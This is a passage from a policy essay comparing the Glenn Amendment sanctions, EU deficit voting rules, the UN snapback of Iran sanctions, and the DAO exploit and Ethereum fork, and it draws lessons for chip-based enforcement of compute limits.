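Congress began to undo the sanctions within nine weeks. On July 14, it exempted agricultural credit, in time for American farmers to compete the next day for a Pakistani order of 365,000 metric tons of wheat. In October, it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so in December, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments about further tests. A 1999 law removed the time limit on waivers. President Bush waived the remaining Glenn sanctions on September 22, 2001, eleven days after the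 attacks on New York and Washington.

Under the 1999 law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Section 2799aa-2*, either country would lose its waivers if it conducted another test. The automatic trigger therefore remained, but the president could now decide how long the existing sanctions lasted.

### The EU's deficit rules

The European Union's treaties limit a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of the country's economic output and its debt to 60 percent. These numbers are as precise as a FLOP limit, but exceeding them only starts a procedure. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* describes the early steps. The European Commission writes a report, a committee gives an opinion on it, and the Commission recommends a decision to the Council, where ministers from the member states vote.

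By November 2003, Germany and France were both running deficits above 3 percent of output. The Commission proposed a formal resolution threatening them with penalties unless they cut their deficits by at least 0.8 percent of output in 2004, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The proposal did not get the majority it needed, and the ministers instead welcomed the two governments' promises to do better and put the procedures on hold.

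The Commission sued, and in its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedures but ruled the Commission's claim about their failure to act inadmissible. King (2004) observed in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the ruling appeared to leave the ministers free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. Although they could not invent a new way to suspend the procedure, they could get much the same result by failing to agree.

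In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU changed who had to win the vote. Under reversed voting, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro-area country takes effect unless the ministers reject it by a qualified majority within ten days. A qualified majority requires a set share of both the countries and their populations, but equal votes are enough to illustrate the change. Suppose there are 18 ministers and a decision needs 12 votes:

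- Under ordinary voting, opponents of a fine can block it with 18 − 12 + 1 = 7 votes.
- Under reversed voting, they need 12.

If seven ministers oppose the fine, they have to win over five more to stop it, and its supporters no longer need a majority.

The first attempt to use the new rule against excessive deficits came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The standard fine was 0.2 percent of output, about €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. But the Commission could recommend a smaller fine, or none, if a country gave good reasons. Both countries asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed in August.

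Reversed voting now protected the two countries, because ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the Commission's recommendation. The Commission had gained much of the political judgment that the ministers had lost. Earlier that year, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered "because it is France" when asked why the Commission had given the country more leeway on its deficit.

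### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Under ordinary Security Council rules, Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to restore the sanctions. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention*, explain how Resolution 2231 avoided this. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, a process known as snapback.

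Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participant could trigger the return of UN sanctions by stating that it believed Iran had broken the deal, without having to prove it. The sanctions would then return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue relief. That resolution needed nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so one permanent member could block it, as could any seven members who declined to vote for it.

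The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. According to The Iran Primer, 13 of the Council's 15 members wrote that the United States had lost the right to do so, and the Council's president took no further action. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions* reported that Secretary-General António Guterres declined to implement the sanctions because of "uncertainty" about their status.

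Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification on August 28, 2025. Two attempts to preserve the relief failed in September. The second received only four votes in favor (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), so it would have failed even without a veto. On September 27, the UN re-established its sanctions list, which contained 43 people and 78 organizations (Iran Watch, 2025).

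The resolution's text was the same in both years, but the results differed because most of the Council and the UN's staff accepted the European notification after rejecting the American one.

Russia and China still deny that the sanctions returned. They argue, among other things, that the Europeans skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments (Sedehi 2026, *UN Sanctions on Iran*). Sedehi notes that the Europeans had once made the same argument about skipped steps against Iran. Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the sanctions ended permanently. Iran repeated this position in a letter of December 2, 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

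This dispute has weakened the sanctions in practice. The committee that oversees them works by consensus, so Russia and China can block its decisions. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that the committee did not meet in the year after its return. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported a US claim that Russia sent fighter aircraft and armored vehicles to Iran in late 2025. If that is true, Russia ignored the restored arms embargo.

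Reversed voting nevertheless changed the legal outcome. The best evidence is a later vote under ordinary rules, in September 2026, when 11 members supported extending the mandate of the experts who were to monitor the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The two countries would almost certainly have vetoed the sanctions themselves if they could have. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*).

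### The DAO and the Ethereum ledger

Ethereum is a network of computers that each keep a copy of the same ledger, which records who owns the network's currency, ether. The network also runs smart contracts, programs that can hold ether and pay it out without anyone's approval. In spring 2016, investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description of what the code was supposed to do.

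On June 17, someone exploited a flaw in the program's withdrawal process, which sent an investor's ether before reducing their recorded balance. The attacker used a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another, so the program kept paying out against the old balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of what investors had put in.

The programmers had set the conditions for a withdrawal in the code, the attacker met them, and computers around the world processed the payments without any official certifying a fact or carrying out an order. Almost nobody except the attacker wanted this result. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to removing judgment from enforcement.

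The same code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave people time to respond. Developers first proposed that the network's operators refuse the attacker's transactions, but dropped the idea after researchers found it would expose the network to a different attack. They then wrote software that would move the fund's ether into a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. In an informal online poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87 percent of the vote was in favor, though the voters held only about 5 percent of all ether.

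Most of the network adopted the change on July 20. A minority refused, on the principle that nobody should alter the ledger to undo a result they disliked. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the stolen currency. The poll was not binding, so the outcome depended on which software each operator chose to run.

### Who had to gather the votes

| Case | Who set the trigger | Who certified the facts | What it took to stop the consequence | Result |
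|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Amendment, 1998 | Congress | The president | A new law | Sanctions within days, then exemptions and waivers |
| EU deficits, 2003 | Treaty governments | The Commission and ministers | Enough ministers to deny a majority | No penalty |
| EU deficits, 2016 | Treaty governments | The Commission and ministers | A Commission recommendation of zero, or a qualified majority against a fine | Fines of zero |
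| Iran snapback, 2025 | The Security Council | Any participant in the deal | Nine votes and no veto | Sanctions restored, but Russia and China reject them |
| The DAO, 2016 | The code's authors | The code | New software that most operators would adopt | Payments made, then reversed on the main ledger |

Automation made the most difference when sanctions took effect unless opponents gathered enough votes to stop them. Russia and China could block the monitoring of sanctions with a veto, but they needed nine votes to keep the sanctions from returning. In 2003, by contrast, supporters of enforcement needed a majority and failed to get one, which benefited Germany and France.

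A penalty may not last even when its opponents bear the burden of stopping it. American farmers and their representatives got an exemption quickly because few members of Congress wanted to lose wheat sales. Putting the burden on opponents also doesn't help if someone can change the penalty before the vote, as the Commission did in 2016.

These cases mostly support the skeptics, who say that automatic sanctions move political judgment rather than remove it. But the people who wrote these procedures did more than move judgment, because they decided years in advance whose disagreement would matter. Snapback took a veto away from two permanent members of the Security Council and let any participant in the deal start the process. Reversed voting in the EU gave the Commission more power and the ministers less.

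Chip designs differ in the same way. An expiring license stops the chip unless the owner obtains a signature, so the owner has to find support for keeping it running. If a ruleset needs five approvers' signatures for any change, a government that wants to loosen it has to persuade all the other approvers. That could be much harder than getting a wheat exemption through Congress.

### What changes when a chip carries out the rule

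Russia can treat the sanctions on Iran as void and keep trading with it. If a government declared a chip's ruleset void, its chips would still enforce the rules, so chip enforcement could remove a kind of political resistance that remained possible under the sanctions on Iran.

It would also remove the discretion of the officials who carry out a penalty. They could not spend five weeks planning how to apply the rule, or decide that abstaining counted as opposing. After the sanctions on India, wheat farmers waited 62 days for an exemption. If the reference cluster had to wait that long, it would lose about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work.

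The DAO is a closer comparison, because its code also acted without officials. But Ethereum's operators could freely install different software, while a chip with secure boot accepts only firmware signed by designated approvers. Chip owners could not replace the rules without the approvers' keys, even if most of them wanted to, and a minority that objected to a change could not simply continue under the old rules.

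The comparison has other weaknesses. These are four famous disputes, and automatic rules that work without dispute attract less attention, so the cases are weak evidence of how often people interfere. The American, European and UN measures punished governments for past conduct, whereas a chip would block a computation before it happened.

Still, the failed American snapback of 2020 shows how much can depend on a detail of the rule. Diplomats could ask whether a country that had left the deal was still a "participant". A chip programmed to act on a signed notice from any participant would only have checked whether the American key was on its list. The notice would have taken effect unless the designers had thought in 2015 to remove the key of a country that left.
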